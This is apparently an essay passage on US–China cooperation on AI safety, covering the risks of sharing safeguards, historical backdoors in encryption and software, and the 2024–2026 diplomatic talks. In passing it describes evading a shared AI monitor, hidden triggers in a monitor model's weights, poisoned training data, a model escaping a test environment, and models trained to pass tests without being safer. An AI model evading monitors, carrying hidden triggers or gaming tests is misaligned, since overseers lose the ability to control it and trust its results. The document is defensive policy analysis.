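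Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier for rivals to work on together than infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise against cooperating on the other two. They compare verification with the Treaty on Open Skies, which limited how much detail an observation aircraft's sensors could record. Data centre inspectors could likewise use a device that measures computing power but cannot read the model.

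The researchers judged only the risks and did not try to compare the benefits. An evaluation that uncovers a dangerous fault in a missile-warning model may be more useful than a dozen agreed definitions, even if it is harder to arrange. The ranking also depends on the details. Sharing a public list of test questions counts as evaluation but reveals little, while verifying the chips in a military data centre could reveal a great deal.

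Civilian researchers already do some of this work. Bucknall and colleagues found that China had been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, when it overtook Britain, although most American papers on AI safety had no foreign authors. Universities and companies may therefore supply some of the personal ties that Ding considers important, but their researchers rarely work on nuclear warning.

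### Help that makes a rival stronger

Some safety methods also make AI more useful. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It makes the model less likely to give harmful replies and better at following instructions. Bucknall and colleagues cite this example, and also mention research finding that models did much better on many tasks when told to think step by step. Instructions like that help testers see the worst a model could do, but they also help people who want to use the model for harm.

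Better safeguards could also lead a rival to take more risks with its weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that B keeps 100 missiles on alert, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accidental launch in a year. The total risk is about 1 in 1,000. If A's advice halves the risk for each missile, but B then feels safe enough to keep 200 on alert, the total risk is again about 1 in 1,000, and A faces twice as many missiles that are ready to fire. A would therefore have to consider B's likely reaction before offering any help.

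The objection is strongest for software that identifies targets, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is usually a better weapon. It is weaker for safeguards that only let an operator stop a system or require a second person's approval. A could focus its help on these safeguards, as the United States did with the early locks, which made Soviet weapons harder to steal without making them more accurate.

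Sharing can also expose the helper. If A tells B what it tests for, B learns what A is worried about and perhaps what A has overlooked. If both countries install the same monitor, B can practise getting past its own copy until it finds a method that works on A's. A single error in the shared design could leave both countries exposed. Bucknall and colleagues suggest following the model of international encryption standards, where countries agree on a general design and build their own secure versions. Separate versions are less likely to contain the same coding errors, although they could still share a flaw in the design.

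### Why a saboteur is a poor supplier of safeguards

Sanger and Broad reported that Pakistan was also wary of American locks because its officials suspected that any American technology in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States disable them. That suspicion was a reason to refuse the help even if there was no kill switch. By then the CIA had reportedly sabotaged shipments from a Pakistani smuggling network, although it is not clear that these officials knew.

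Such distrust can last for years, as it did in encryption. In 2006 the American standards agency NIST approved a random-number generator promoted by the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers pointed out that whoever had chosen the generator's constants might be able to predict its output. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness, and NIST withdrew the generator the following year. The NSA later proposed two encryption methods, Simon and Speck, as international standards. Nobody had found a backdoor in them, but experts from allied countries including Germany, Japan and Israel worried that the agency knew how to break them. The International Organization for Standardization rejected both in 2018.

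The case also weakens Bucknall and colleagues' judgement that working on protocols gives a rival no direct way to do harm. The generator was part of a published standard, and anyone who followed it exactly would have installed the weakness. Written rules are safer than software only if readers can check the purpose of everything in them.

Even a slight suspicion of tampering can give a state good reason to refuse a rival's safeguard. Suppose state A offers state B a monitor for its AI systems. A sound monitor would lower B's chance of a serious AI accident by 2 percentage points, while a doctored one would raise it by 30. B should then refuse the monitor if it thinks there is more than about a 6 per cent chance that A has tampered with it. If A has sabotaged B before, B may put the chance higher than that. Refusal also hurts A, which remains exposed to an accident that a sound monitor might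 have prevented.

A's planners could easily overlook this drawback of sabotage. The officials who approve a covert operation may not know that their colleagues are negotiating a safety agreement, and the damage may appear only years later, when someone discovers the operation. The discovery can also lead B to throw out sound safeguards that A supplied earlier, because B has no easy way to know that A didn't tamper with them.

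### Independent checks and open publication

Bucknall and colleagues propose countering hidden backdoors in verification tools by developing the tools in public and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. B's engineers could then read the code and build the tool on their own computers. Experts in neutral State C could do the same, and would have less reason than either rival to hide what they found. In the monitor example, suppose B refuses because it puts the chance of tampering at 10 per cent. If independent checks would catch nine out of ten doctored monitors, and this one passes, the chance falls to about 1 per cent and B should accept.

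A patient saboteur can compromise even public code. Someone spent more than two years winning the trust of the maintainers of XZ Utils, a free compression tool, and in 2024 hid a backdoor in it. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a computer took about half a second longer than he expected, and he could trace the delay to the backdoor because the code was public. But he found it largely by luck, after it had already reached early versions of several widely used systems.

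Openness helps less if the safeguard is itself an AI model. A's engineers could publish all of a monitor's weights, and nobody could tell from reading them whether the monitor would ignore a particular trigger. B would do better to take A's written method and train its own monitor on its own data. B should also be wary of training data from A, because the poisoned examples in the Hitler experiment each looked harmless alone. This approach resembles the sharing of early nuclear locks, where the United States passed on an idea and the recipient built the device.

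Developers can also train a model to pass a published test without making the model safer. Two rivals could publish how they write and score their tests but keep the questions secret. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of secure testing environments, in which a model can be tested without its owner seeing the questions. Both sides would have to trust the environment, so it would need the same independent checks as the monitor.

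### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Part of the problem was what Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a "mismatch" between the technical experts on the American side and the political and foreign policy officials on the Chinese side. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

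The channel lapsed when the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The two governments then held no official talks on AI for more than two years, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Trump and President Xi had agreed to resume the talks (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

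Before Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of possible threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. After the visit, both governments stated in writing that they had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and had agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

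The quoted commitments do not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or mention sabotage. An American agency that found Chinese code in a warning model, or a Chinese laboratory whose model had escaped its test environment, would have to decide for itself whether to use the channel and consider how much a report would reveal. The quoted text also does not mention the early warnings that officials discussed in New York.

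The incident channel is more likely to last if the two governments use it for routine business. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing arrangement based partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that such talks survive when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something useful from them. Even so, China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they did not resume until April 2024.
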